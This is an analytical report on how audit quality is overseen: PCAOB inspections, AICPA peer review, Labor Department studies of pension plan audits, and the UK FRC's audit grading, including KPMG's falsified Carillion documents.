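The strongest US evidence on how audit firms respond to criticism concerns internal control. Between 2005 and 2009, auditors issued fewer adverse opinions on companies' controls and more clean ones to companies whose accounts turned out to be materially wrong. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether firms had enough evidence for these opinions.

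DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, compared audit firms whose control audits drew more criticism with those whose audits drew less, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. Firms that drew more criticism later issued more adverse opinions. They also charged higher fees, presumably because they were doing more work.

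The increase in adverse opinions included companies that deserved them because their accounts were wrong at the time. A firm acting only out of fear might have issued them to everyone. Adverse opinions also increase the risk that the client will dismiss the auditor, as DeFond and Lennox note. The firms are therefore unlikely to have changed only their paperwork.

It is harder to say whether these firms learned anything. Gipper and colleagues suspect that auditors often know how to do better work but won't pay for it until a regulator makes them. If so, deterrence explains most of the apparent learning.

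Research on corporate tax planning offers some indirect evidence that auditors learn from inspections. *Spillover Effects of Auditor Regulation on Corporate Tax Planning Effectiveness* (Blann, Goldman and Kleppe, 2026) found that companies' tax planning became more effective after their auditor first became subject to inspection. The effect was stronger among companies that bought more tax services from their auditor. Inspectors often examine how auditors test a company's tax accounts, and the researchers suggest that auditors learned more about tax to satisfy them, then passed this knowledge on to clients.

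This explanation is plausible because fear of inspectors alone wouldn't help a client plan its taxes. But Blann and colleagues couldn't observe what auditors knew about tax planning or rule out an effect from other parts of the Act. Congress also didn't create the PCAOB to help companies plan their taxes.

### Relaxing after a good inspection

Aobdia (2018), in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, followed individual audits after inspectors had reviewed them. When inspectors found a deficiency, the firm put more effort into that client's later audits and into uninspected audits by the same office or partner. When they found none, the firm put less effort into the client's later audits, and the quality of the client's accounts fell.

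Aobdia concludes that in several cases auditors moved towards the level of work needed to avoid a finding. This would be reasonable if the PCAOB had set that level correctly, but a problem if difficult clients needed more work than inspectors usually ask for.

Some of the fall may have happened anyway. A team that worked unusually hard one year would be more likely to pass, and would probably do less the next year even without an inspection. But auditors seem to prepare for reviews they expect. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, Aobdia and Petacchi studied large firms' reviews of their own audits. Staff can often predict these reviews. Teams put extra effort into the audits that the firm later selected, which made a good rating more likely. After a good rating, they returned to their previous level of effort.

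The accounts improved somewhat during the year of the review, so the extra effort wasn't all for show. After a bad rating, teams worked harder on the client's later audits, but the accounts improved only if the PCAOB had not found the firm's review programme deficient. An earlier draft, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth*, suggests that under weak programmes the extra effort probably went into excessive documentation.

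These results matter for the PCAOB staff's proposal to rely more on firms' internal tests. If inspectors accept a firm's ratings without checking them, they may be judging the firm by the audits on which its staff tried hardest.

### Fear of this inspection and the next

Auditors may work hard to pass the current inspection or to avoid stricter ones later. *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) proposes a way to separate these motives. In its model, the chance that inspectors report a deficiency is the chance that one exists multiplied by the chance that inspectors find and report it. The chance that a deficiency exists depends on the auditor's effort, and the chance that inspectors find and report it depends on how closely they look. They look more closely if the firm's last inspection went badly.

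Suppose a firm that works hard has a 20% chance of a deficiency and a firm that cuts corners has a 50% chance. Suppose also that inspectors report 60% of deficiencies at firms with a clean record and 90% at firms with a bad one.

| Chance of a reported deficiency | Clean record | Bad record |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm works hard** | 12% | 18% |
| **Firm cuts corners** | 30% | 45% |

In an example with invented numbers, a firm with a clean record that works hard this year cuts its chance of a reported deficiency, and so of a bad record next year, by 18 percentage points. If the firm keeps working hard, a bad record would raise next year's risk of a deficiency by 6 points, so this year's hard work lowers that risk by about 1 point (0.18 × 6). Nearly all the deterrence in this example therefore comes from the current inspection.

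The real numbers may be very different, and Liu and Matsuno's paper is a proposal without results. They plan to use audit hours and similar data as a rough measure of effort. If they find that auditors care mostly about the current inspection, the PCAOB would be taking a risk by reading far fewer files at firms with good records, because those firms would have less to fear.

### What inspectors and auditors report

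Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into Auditor Public Oversight Boards*, surveyed 170 inspectors from regulators in 20 countries about how often auditors respond to inspections in various ways.

| Response to inspection feedback | Inspectors who see it "frequently" or "very frequently" |
|---|---|
| **More documentation** | 86% |
| **Firm-wide training** | 83% |
| **More audit testing** | 64% |
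| **Removing weaker partners from public company audits** | 39% |

More inspectors saw extra documentation than extra testing, so some auditors may be writing more about the same work. But the survey suggests that much of the response is real, because inspections had a stronger effect on accruals where inspectors reported more training, testing and documentation.

Four-fifths of inspectors agreed that auditors respond because they want to keep criticism out of the inspection report, and 74% agreed that they want to reduce the risk of penalties. These motives fit deterrence better than learning. Most inspectors (57%) also thought auditors ignored feedback about mistakes they believed were one-offs.

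Only 8% of inspectors said auditors never alter closed files before an inspection, while 48% called it rare. One third said auditors never improperly obtain confidential information about upcoming inspections. Inspections had a weaker effect on audit quality where inspectors thought such leaks were more common, as one would expect from the KPMG case.

People who choose to work as inspectors probably believe that inspections are useful. Auditors are much more critical. Hanlon and Shroff describe a 2019 study in which Westermann and colleagues surveyed and interviewed auditors of various ranks and concluded that PCAOB inspections had led firms to manage impressions and adopt "functionally stupid" work practices. In other interviews, auditors complained that many deficiencies are really differences in professional judgement and that inspectors lack expertise.

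Auditors and inspectors both have an interest in their answers. Inspectors see many more firms than an auditor does, but auditors know better which parts of their work exist only to satisfy an inspector. They are probably right that inspections produce some useless paperwork. But inspections seem to do more than that, since useless paperwork wouldn't lead firms to issue more adverse opinions to companies whose accounts are wrong.

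### The missing cost side

Even if inspections improve audits, they may not be worth what they cost. Gipper and colleagues say they did not examine whether the benefits exceed the costs. DeFond and Lennox found that fees rose after critical inspections, but investors may get either a better audit or just more documentation for the higher fee.

Some costs fall on organisations that the PCAOB doesn't oversee. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* reports that public companies suddenly needed more audit work and the supply of auditors couldn't grow quickly enough. As a result, fee increases at non-profits more than doubled, and private companies used accounts checked by an outside accountant 12% less in bank financing. These were effects of the whole Act, so nobody can tell from them how much inspections contributed.

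The benefits are just as hard to measure in dollars. An inspection that prevents one large fraud could pay for many years of oversight, but prevented frauds don't appear in the data. Comparing different kinds of inspection would be more practical. For example, the PCAOB could randomly assign some small firms to more frequent visits, then compare later restatements, audit hours and fees. The experiment would need many firms and several years to detect a modest effect, but the PCAOB already has the authority to inspect small firms more often than every three years.

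## Peer review of firms that audit private companies

The PCAOB inspects only firms that audit issuers or securities brokers. Thousands of other American firms audit private companies, charities, local governments and pension plans, and they still get their outside check from peer review, which the AICPA runs. Peer reviewers carried out about 6,300 reviews a year from 2023 to 2025, while the PCAOB's report on its 2025 inspections covered 143 firms.

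About 16,500 firms belong to the programme. The AICPA made peer review compulsory for its members' firms in 1988, and 53 states and territories have since made it a condition of a licence. A firm that refuses a review can therefore lose the right to do audits. The profession couldn't make that threat in Andersen's day. New York at first exempted firms with fewer than three accountants, but its legislature ended the exemption in 2017. The largest firms need peer reviews too, because PCAOB inspectors don't look at their audits of private companies.

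Most of the firms are very small. In Virginia, 275 of the 378 enrolled firms have five or fewer professionals, according to the state's society of accountants, VSCPA.

### From hiring a reviewer to the final grade

A firm has a review every three years, covering one year of its work. A firm that performs audits gets a system review, in which the reviewer reads a sample of its engagements and judges whether its quality control system is sound and whether staff follow it. A firm that does only lighter work gets an engagement review, in which the reviewer checks some of that work without judging the system. Lighter work includes compilations, in which an accountant arranges a client's figures into financial statements without testing them.

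The firm chooses its reviewer, who usually works at another audit firm, and pays for the review. The AICPA sets fairly modest limits on who can be the reviewer. Its guidance on independence, reprinted in the New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026), bans reciprocal reviews. If Firm A reviews Firm B, B can't do A's next review, but it can do a later one once other firms have reviewed them both. Firm A may review B after auditing B's pension plan or commenting on B's quality-control documents, but it may not design B's quality controls and then review them.

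Only about 740 people led all the reviews from 2023 to 2025, an average of eight or nine a year each. A reviewer who leads that many could lose business by getting a reputation for failing firms. As a partial safeguard, the bodies that run the programme may pick reviewers for extra checks if they pass an unusually high share of firms.

The reviewer, not the firm, picks the engagements to read. If the firm does certain kinds of high-risk work, the sample must include some of it. These "must-select" engagements include audits of employee benefit plans (mostly pension plans), larger banks, and organisations that receive government money. In the system reviews that committees accepted in 2025, reviewers read about 7,700 audits, or three per firm.

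If a firm audits a pension plan and never compares the workers' contributions with the payroll, the reviewer should mark the audit as nonconforming, meaning it broke professional standards in a material way, and then look for the cause. If one employee skipped a page of a good checklist, the reviewer may tell the partners and leave the matter out of the report. If nobody at the firm has any training in pension audits, the fault is in the system, and the report should describe it as a deficiency. If the faults are so serious that the system can't be relied on at all, the firm fails the review.

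A firm can therefore do a bad audit and still pass a system review. Engagement reviews are stricter in this respect. A firm passes with deficiencies if at least one, but not all, of its engagements are nonconforming, and fails if all of them are. Oregon's society of accountants, OSCPA, notes that a firm with only one engagement can fail on that engagement alone.

The AICPA's oversight report of April 2026, which is in the same New York agenda, gives the latest grades.

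| Reviews accepted in 2025 | System reviews | Engagement reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 2,135 (82%) | 2,586 (84%) |
| **Pass with deficiencies** | 296 (11%) | 316 (10%) |
| **Fail** | 165 (6%) | 164 (5%) |

The share of failures varies a lot by state. Pennsylvania's society of accountants handles the reviews of most New York firms, and in 2025, 23 of those firms' 188 system reviews (12%) ended in a fail. In Virginia, one of 61 did. The New York firms may be weaker or their reviewers stricter, and the totals don't show which.

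### The committee and the corrections

The grade from a system review becomes final only when a committee of at least three accountants accepts it. Technical reviewers check the documents before they go to a committee, and can approve some engagement reviews themselves. Twenty-four bodies, mostly state societies of accountants, run these committees. AICPA staff and volunteers sat in on 58 committee meetings in 2025 and studied 218 of the reviews on the agenda. Their comments led the committees to delay or defer 14 of those reviews. Committees therefore miss some problems, though the observers chose reviews partly by how risky they looked.

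The committee can also order a firm to improve. In 2025 committees imposed 3,130 requirements, more than half of them training courses. In 332 cases the firm had to let an outsider check some of its work before issuing it, which protects clients much better than training because it can stop a bad report from going out.

Firms that repeatedly receive non-passing reports can lose their place in the programme. After three in a row, which normally takes six years, the presumption under the rules is that the committee will refer the firm to a hearing. But the AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025) shows that in 2024, 14 of the 24 bodies fell short at least once in assessing such firms. This is the programme's weakest point, because a firm with three non-passing reports has already had two chances to improve.

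State licensing boards can use a restricted website to see a firm's report, its reply and the corrections it agreed to make. The AICPA publishes national totals and the names of firms it expels, but only the firm, the reviewer and the committee see lesser findings.

Even the states want more information. New York's oversight committee complains of a "lack of cooperation and transparency by the AICPA". In 2025 the committee's staff noticed that the restricted website listed expelled firms only as "Not Enrolled". The AICPA took several months to correct this, and it couldn't give the committee a full list of firms. The AICPA also criticised one of the 24 bodies for telling state boards when firms resigned from the programme, which its rules forbid. Many resignations are innocent, but a licensing board has good reason to want to know when a firm leaves just before a review.

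### What the Labor Department found in pension audits

Most employee benefit plans with more than 100 participants must have an audit, and the U.S. Department of Labor can read the audit files. Its *Audit Quality Study* (2023) examined a random sample of 307 audits of plan years beginning in 2020, grouped by how many plans the firm audited. It estimated that 30% of such audits had at least one major deficiency, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

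The plans with deficient audits held an estimated $928 billion and covered 11.7 million people, though a deficient audit doesn't mean any of the money was missing. The most common faults were in the auditing of participants' data and contributions. For example, an auditor might fail to check that money taken from workers' pay had reached the plan.

The previous study, published in 2015, examined 400 audits of 2011 filings and found major deficiencies in 39%. The U.S. Department of Labor said at the time that the "patchwork of regulations and rules needs to be overhauled". In both studies, firms that audited few plans did far worse.

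| Plans the firm audited that year | Deficient audits, 2011 | Deficient audits, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **1–2** | 76% | 70% |
| **3–5** | 68% | 51% |
| **6–24** | 67% | 50% |
| **25–99** | 42% | 38% |
| **100 or more** | 12% | 17% |
| **All** | 39% | 30% |

Most of the improvement came from a change in who did the audits. The number of firms auditing plans fell from 7,330 to 4,300, and firms that audited 100 or more plans increased their share of the audits from 42% to 55%. If each size group had kept its 2011 deficiency rate, this shift would still have lowered the overall rate from 39% to 31%. Only firms that audited 6 to 24 plans improved by a statistically significant amount.

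The Labor Department also looked up the firms' peer reviews. Of the 105 deficient audits in the sample, 96 came from firms whose peer review rating was "pass". The department concluded that peer review doesn't help identify bad plan audits.

Firms with a "pass" did 96 of the 105 deficient audits largely because they did 295 of the 307 audits in the sample. About a third of their audits were deficient, compared with 7 of the 10 audits by firms that had passed with deficiencies. But the firms with the lower grade mostly audited few plans, and from that alone one would expect five or six of their ten audits to be deficient. A pension plan could therefore have learned little from the grade that it couldn't have learned by asking the firm how many plans it audited.

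Membership of the AICPA's voluntary quality centre for benefit plan auditors was a somewhat better indicator of audit quality. Members' audits were deficient in 83 of 276 cases (30%) and non-members' in 22 of 31 (71%), although members also tended to audit more plans.

The Labor Department's figures also allow a rough test of whether peer reviewers are lenient. Most firms that audit plans audit only a few, so the 2020 rates imply a 56% chance of finding a major deficiency in one plan audit from a randomly chosen firm. Peer reviewers do something close to this, and in 2025 they judged only 12% of the plan audits they read to be nonconforming. "Major deficiency" and "nonconforming" are defined differently, a new standard for plan audits took effect between the two dates, and some weak firms have probably stopped auditing plans. These differences probably don't account for the whole gap.

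### What the AICPA's experts found

The AICPA's own checks support the same conclusion. In 2014 it approved a programme in which a specialist re-reads one must-select engagement that a peer reviewer has already read, and compares their conclusions. The AICPA tells the peer reviewer only after the report is submitted, so the reviewer cannot prepare for the check.

It picks some of these cases at random and others for risk. The random ones give the fairer picture:

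| Year | Engagements re-read | Faulty, according to the specialist | Of these, caught by the peer reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2015** | 85 | 47 | 26 (55%) |
| **2016** | 41 | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| **2017** | 54 | 21 | 13 (62%) |
| **2018** | 95 | 47 | 33 (70%) |
| **2019** | 77 | 44 | 35 (80%) |
| **2022** | 81 | 36 | 26 (72%) |
| **2023** | 62 | 23 | 12 (52%) |
| **2024** | 70 | 24 | 14 (58%) |
| **2025 (unfinished)** | 42 | 16 | 5 (31%) |

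Over the nine years, specialists found 276 faulty engagements, and peer reviewers had missed 103 of them, or 37%. Reviewers sometimes did much worse in the cases chosen for risk. In 2015, they had missed 41 of the 57 faulty engagements in that group, or 72%.

These are some of the hardest audits, so reviewers probably do better on simpler ones. Specialists can also be too strict, although a second AICPA group checks that the faults they report are material. Many of those faults were basic. Some auditors hadn't tested whether a charity or a town had followed the conditions on its federal grants, and others hadn't properly read a pension plan's annual filing before signing their report.

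The results don't show whether the reviewers missed these faults or saw them and kept quiet. The AICPA distinguishes reviewers who knew enough to spot a fault from those who didn't, but its annual report doesn't give the number in each group. The numbers matter because training would help only the reviewers who didn't know enough.

In April 2025 the AICPA wrote that its oversight and training had improved peer reviewers' performance. The results support this for 2016 to 2019 but not for later years. The AICPA left that sentence out of its 2026 report. The latest figure, for 2025, is based on 16 faulty engagements, with about a third of the sample still to come. But the 2024 figure fell only from 63% to 58% when its sample was completed, so the final result for 2025 will probably be poor too.

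### Evidence that the grades mean something

A lenient grader can still rank firms in roughly the right order, and academic research suggests that peer reviewers did.

Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, studied peer reviews of firms with issuer clients under the system that the PCAOB replaced. They found that firms gained clients after a clean report and lost clients after a modified or adverse one. Companies would have had no reason to react if they had thought the reviewers and firms were just doing each other favors. The result shows that clients believed the reports, but not that the reports were accurate.

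Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009) came closer to testing that in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* Using data from a company that insures local and regional audit firms against malpractice claims, they found that firms with more weaknesses in their peer reviews were more likely to face a claim over an alleged audit failure. A claim isn't proof of a bad audit, but the people who bring claims are outside the profession and have no reason to protect the auditor, so this study is the best evidence in favour of peer review.

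However, it supports the details of a review more than the grade. The number of weaknesses was the useful signal, but the report now describes only those serious enough to count as deficiencies. Two firms with a "pass" look the same even if one had no findings and the other had six.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that clients moved between audit firms in line with peer review reports, but not in line with the PCAOB inspection reports that replaced them. Lennox and Pittman argued that people now knew less about the quality of audit firms, because the PCAOB gives no overall rating and keeps its criticisms of quality control secret. Inspections may still improve audits in other ways, as later research on the PCAOB suggests. But peer review informed clients better, since a company's directors can use a rating of "pass with deficiencies" more easily than a list of faults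 in the audits of unnamed clients.

### The case for a gentle system

The AICPA designed peer review to correct faults, not to punish them. A sole practitioner who audits two small charities may do a bad audit because she doesn't know that a standard has changed. A course and someone to check her work may be all she needs, and she is more likely to be frank with a reviewer who isn't trying to take away her licence.

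State regulators can also punish firms. New York's oversight committee monitored 132 firms with poor grades during 2025, and 84 of them completed their corrections. It referred 31 cases to the state's disciplinary office for serious breaches of the peer review rules. This division of labour is sensible, but it works only if the state knows what the reviewers found.

Cost is another good argument. Small firms can't easily spread the expense of an inspection over many clients, and charities would pay some of it. If stricter reviews drove small firms out of auditing, some clients might struggle to find an auditor. But the Labor Department's figures suggest that fewer, more specialised auditors would serve pension plans better.

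The AICPA also defends the overall grade. According to the Labor Department, the AICPA has long argued that one deficient engagement, sometimes in a field that is a minor part of the firm's work, may not justify a grade below "pass". That is fair to a firm with 200 good audits and one bad one. But a pension plan choosing an auditor cares how well the firm audits pension plans, and will naturally take a "pass" to mean that it can audit them.

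The Labor Department would like these firms to have an additional engagement review of their plan audits, preferably by a reviewer who specialises in them. A cheaper option would be to keep the overall grade and add a line for each must-select category showing how many engagements the reviewer read and how many met the standards, which the reviewer already knows.

### New rules and an ageing pool of reviewers

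Besides the expert re-reviews, the AICPA has required more training for people who review must-select engagements and has set performance targets for the 24 bodies. It also had to find firms that weren't taking part in peer review. After the 2015 study, the Labor Department gave the AICPA its list of the 7,330 firms auditing benefit plans, and about 1,000 of them were not properly enrolled. A similar check later found 300.

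New AICPA standards on firms' quality-control systems, similar in approach to the PCAOB's QC 1000, took effect in December 2025. Reviewers now must judge whether a firm identified the right risks, which is harder than checking whether it followed a manual.

The most disputed change of 2026 affects audit firms with private equity backing. Investors can't normally own an audit firm outright, so they buy its tax and consulting business. The accountants keep a separate audit firm, which rents its staff and offices from the investors' company. Reviews of these firms scheduled since February 28, 2026 must go through the AICPA's National Peer Review Committee instead of a state society. The AICPA expects the rule to last no more than a year, according to *National PRC Administration Requirement Update Announced* (2026), a notice from OSCPA, a state society of accountants.

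Critics replied that the AICPA had offered no evidence that these firms were riskier, and that small ones might struggle to find a qualified reviewer. The AICPA should have produced some evidence. Still, a reviewer needs to understand who controls such a firm to judge whether it is independent of its clients, and few reviewers have much experience with this. The AICPA also bars two firms from reviewing each other if the same investor controls both firms' sister companies.

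Since June 2026, every enrolled firm has had to complete an annual questionnaire about outside investors and automated tools. A firm that has never had a system review must also report whether it has begun to do audits or plans to. Otherwise, it could do its first audits almost three years before a reviewer saw any of them.

A further proposal would send some complaints against accountants to peer review instead of the AICPA's ethics division, which investigates alleged breaches of the AICPA's code of conduct. The AICPA intended to publish the proposal for comment in September 2026. According to the August edition of the New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026), the AICPA's reason is that reviewers can look at the whole firm and not only at one accountant. This could help find the cause of a bad audit, but it would also move complaints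 about misconduct into a programme that mostly prescribes training.

The programme may soon be short of reviewers. Nearly half of those who do the most reviews are over 60, and many plan to retire within five years. In its draft strategy for 2027 to 2030, the AICPA proposes apprenticeships for new reviewers and less paperwork for existing ones. The AICPA will also decide whether to replace the current model with one that relies more on automation and checks riskier firms sooner.

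According to the same draft, the AICPA wants to present peer review as "a partner in quality improvement rather than a punitive compliance mechanism". A softer image may attract new reviewers, but it seems unlikely to help reviewers catch more faulty engagements. They had missed 42 of the 99 identified in random re-reviews since 2022.

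## How the UK grades audits and reports on firms

American peer reviewers give one grade to a whole firm. In Britain, a regulator grades each audit it inspects and publishes the totals for each large firm, but not the grades of individual audits.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the UK. Its Audit Quality Review team mainly inspects audits of "public interest entities", which include UK-listed companies, banks and certain insurers. According to the FRC's *Audit Quality Review (overview)*, the team also inspects audits of some other large clients, such as Lloyd's insurance syndicates and the biggest local public bodies. Professional bodies such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) inspect most other audits on the FRC's behalf.

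### Which audits the inspectors pick

The FRC inspects the 12 largest firms every year and the others every three or six years. Its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 audits, mostly of accounts for years ending between June 2024 and May 2025. The Big Four, BDO and Forvis Mazars did 103 of them.

Inspectors favour audits that matter most to the market or carry the most risk. The FRC's *Developments in Audit 2021* (2021) classes an audit as higher-risk if, for example, the client is in financial difficulty, its accounts depend on very uncertain estimates, or the auditor has found weak controls. In the latest cycle, inspectors also picked some lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality between the two groups. With only 103 audits in all, they could easily have missed a modest difference. PCAOB inspectors had a similar finding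 at PwC.

As in the United States, inspectors read only parts of each audit. They most often choose revenue and the value of long-term assets, and they don't check whether the auditor followed every rule.

### What separates the four grades

Inspectors sort problems into "key findings" and less serious "other findings", which largely determine the grade.

| Grade | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
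| **Good** | Nothing worth reporting as a finding |
| **Limited improvements required** | One or more other findings, but no key findings |
| **Improvements required** | At least one key finding, such as too little evidence or a poor judgement on an important matter |
| **Significant improvements required** | Key findings so serious that they probably cast some doubt on the audit opinion |

Suppose a retailer owns a chain of garden centres, which its accounts value at £50 million. If the chain is worth less than that, the retailer must write it down, which accountants call an impairment. The managers expect the chain to produce £4 million of cash next year and 3% more each year after that. Discounting future cash at 10% a year, they value the chain at £4 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.03), or about £57 million, and see no need for a write-down. With growth of 1%, the same formula gives about £44 million,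 and the retailer would have to write off about £6 million, which is more than the £2 million the auditor considers material.

If the auditors compare the 3% with past sales and outside forecasts and record why it is reasonable, the audit could earn a "good". If they do all that but don't document how they checked one of the smaller costs in the forecast, inspectors might make an "other finding" and grade the audit "limited improvements required".

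Suppose the auditors accept 3% growth because the managers used the same figure last year. The result depends on that number, so accepting it on those grounds would probably be a key finding, and the grade would fall to "improvements required". If the file also contained a memo in which a specialist estimated growth at nearer 1%, and the auditors ignored it, inspectors could reasonably give the lowest grade. The accounts might still be right, because the chain might grow by 3% a year.

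Key findings vary a lot. The FRC describes a BDO team that did too little work on the value of a parent company's investments and missed a material misstatement. An EY team didn't notice that a client's failure to file the necessary interim accounts made its dividend unlawful.

One key finding is enough to put an audit in one of the two lower grades, while an audit with ten other findings but no key ones still gets "limited improvements required". Firms therefore have good reason to dispute whether a finding is key, as American firms would dispute severity under the scale that PCAOB staff have proposed. The distinction also affects the FRC's headline figure, which combines the top two grades, so the public can't tell how many audits were "good".

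If an audit receives either of the lower grades, the FRC may require the firm to do more work or reconsider its audit opinion. The FRC also considers whether to take the case further, but only a small proportion of these cases lead to a formal investigation.

### Who learns what

The FRC sends the audit firm and the chair of the client's audit committee a confidential report with the grade, all the findings and the firm's planned response. It also offers the chair a call to discuss the report. This is better than the American system, where an audit committee depends on the audit firm to share what inspectors found.

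The FRC publishes a list of the companies whose audits it has inspected and updates it every quarter, but it doesn't publish those audits' grades. The PCAOB, by contrast, describes the faults in individual audits without naming the companies.

The FRC published a separate report on each major firm from 2012 to 2025, according to the FRC's *Audit Supervision Reports*. In 2026 it moved this material into the annual review. Each of the six largest firms has a chapter with five years of grades, the main findings, examples of good work and the firm's reply. For the first time, the review also has a short overview of each of the next six firms, but it gives only their combined inspection results.

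Auditors can learn more from the FRC's *Audit Quality Review* of October 2025, which describes key findings from two years of inspections without naming the clients. Of the findings about impairment, 68% concerned failures to challenge or evaluate managers' assumptions, as in the garden centre example.

The FRC also doesn't publish most of the conditions it attaches to firms' registration, such as requiring a plan to improve their audits. The 2026 review describes one unnamed firm that had to produce such a plan. The firm's clients may not know that their auditor is under special supervision.

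### The results for 2026

The table shows how many inspected audits at each firm received one of the top two grades.

| Firm | 2021/22 | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KPMG** | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 | 17 of 19 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| **Deloitte** | 14 of 17 | 14 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| **EY** | 11 of 17 | 16 of 20 | 13 of 17 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 (90%) |
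| **PwC** | 15 of 18 | 14 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| **Forvis Mazars** | 4 of 8 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| **BDO** | 7 of 12 | 9 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 7 of 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |

Of the 116 audits inspected, 79% received one of the top two grades, the same as the year before. The number with the lowest grade fell from ten to three. At firms outside the largest six, only 46% of audits received one of the top two grades, up from 38%.

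The FRC warns against using these results to compare firms directly. This is good advice for the Big Four, since only one or two audits separate KPMG from PwC. BDO's result is harder to dismiss. If BDO and the Big Four were equally good and inspectors had picked audits at random, BDO would have about a 1 in 1,400 chance of having at least seven of the five firms' 14 weaker audits. Inspectors didn't pick at random, but BDO has also had poor results for years, and the FRC calls its level of recurring findings "unacceptable".

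PwC's total is 19 because the FRC left out the firm's audit of the retailer WH Smith, having opened an investigation into it before the inspection was finished. If inspectors had given that audit one of the lower grades, PwC's rate would have been 85% instead of 89%. The FRC should say what the rate would be with such audits included, because an audit under investigation is more likely than most to be bad.

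KPMG did best in the FRC's inspections but worst in the ICAEW's, which cover clients such as private companies and charities. Only five of the eight KPMG audits the ICAEW reviewed were good or generally acceptable, compared with all ten the year before. KPMG said that the lack of time to stand back and reflect was more evident in these audits, where the firm didn't routinely assign extra support from outside the audit team. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a firm's FRC results may overstate the quality of its work for less prominent clients.

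Over the longer term, the share of all inspected audits in the top two grades rose from 62% in 2019/20 to 80% in 2024/25, despite a fall in 2023/24. These totals include some audits that the annual review leaves out. The share given the lowest grade rose before it fell. It was 3.6% in 2017/18 and 8% in 2019/20, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2021), and reached 11% in 2023/24 by the FRC's count. The clearest improvement is therefore recent, and as with the PCAOB's results, we can't tell from the grades alone how much of it comes from better audits.

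### False documents at KPMG

Inspectors can grade an audit fairly only if the audit file is genuine. KPMG audited Carillion, a large British construction and outsourcing company that collapsed in January 2018. When FRC inspectors reviewed KPMG's audit of Carillion's 2016 accounts, members of the audit team created documents, including meeting minutes, and passed them off as records made during the audit. KPMG staff also misled inspectors reviewing the firm's 2014 audit of Regenersis, a technology services company.

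KPMG, rather than the inspectors, discovered the misconduct in an internal investigation and reported it to the FRC. In July 2022 an independent tribunal fined the firm £14.4 million, reduced from £20 million because KPMG had reported itself and cooperated. The tribunal also fined the partner in charge of the Carillion audit £250,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years.

The discount was sensible because the FRC might never have learned about the minutes without KPMG's report. The PCAOB similarly needed a senior manager to come forward at Deloitte Brazil. But firms should not expect to benefit from hiding a bad audit and confessing later. In October 2023 the FRC also fined KPMG £21 million for its audits of Carillion.

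### The Kingman review and the missing regulator

After Carillion collapsed, the government asked Sir John Kingman, a former Treasury official, to review the FRC. In December 2018, his *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* made 83 recommendations, including replacing the FRC with the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, an independent regulator created by law and accountable to Parliament. The government accepted the case for reform.

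One of Kingman's concerns was that the FRC relied partly on a voluntary levy from audit firms. The review warned that this could make the FRC less willing to "bite the hand that feeds", according to Tax Research UK's *The Kingman Review largely fails on reform to the structure of audit* (2018). In the United States, audit firms had refused in 2000 to pay the Public Oversight Board for an inquiry they disliked. Kingman wanted a levy required by law.

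The government set out its plans in a March 2021 white paper, which drew more than 600 responses. In July 2024 a new government promised a draft bill. But in July 2026, more than seven years after the review, the FRC was still legally a private company and still publishing its results under its old name.

The delay hasn't stopped inspections, because the FRC already has legal powers over auditors. It has also made some changes by agreement, such as the Big Four's 2020 commitment to separate their audit practices from their other businesses in Britain so that audit partners would concentrate on audits. The FRC considers all four materially compliant, although in the latest cycle it fully assessed only two and accepted written confirmation from the others. The missing law matters more for changes that firms don't want, such as publishing the grades of their audits.

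### Whether to publish the grades

Britain's competition authority recommended in 2014 that the 350 largest listed companies publish the grade and main findings of any FRC inspection of their audit. The FRC advised them not to publish the grade. FM Magazine's *UK FRC rejects call for companies to publish audit inspection grade* (2014) reports that the FRC feared a "single figure" could mislead readers and distract them from the main issues. The FRC wanted audit committees to describe any significant findings in their own words.

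The Kingman review, by contrast, recommended working towards publishing each inspection report in full, including the grade, but said this would require a high level of confidence in the inspections. It also recommended that the FRC publish anonymous versions in the meantime. The government first planned a law that would let the regulator publish reports without anyone's consent. As IAS Plus' *Publication of AQR reports* explains, the government instead asked the FRC to keep seeking consent from the audit firm and the company.

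The argument for publication is that people rely on these audits. In 2021 the FRC said that the share of large firms' audits needing improvement was still unacceptably high. Tax Research UK's *We need to know which audits are not up to scratch* (2021) argues that the regulator should name the companies when results are this serious, so that people who use their accounts can protect themselves.

The same article shows why the FRC worries about misunderstandings. It reports that 29% of 103 audits, or about 30, needed "significant improvement", but the FRC gave its lowest grade to only seven of the 147 audits it inspected that year. The 29% must also include audits with the second-lowest grade. If people who follow audit regulation closely can confuse the two grades, many shareholders would too.

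Publication would have other drawbacks. A company's share price might fall because of its auditor's mistake, even if its accounts were correct. Audit firms would probably contest more key findings, which would slow inspections, and some might drop difficult clients to protect their record.

The risk of confusion is a better reason to publish the findings with the grade than to publish neither. A shareholder who read that the auditor hadn't challenged the garden centres' 3% growth rate could ask the directors about it. American research by Acito and colleagues suggests investors would use the information, since share prices responded to inspection results when readers could identify the company.

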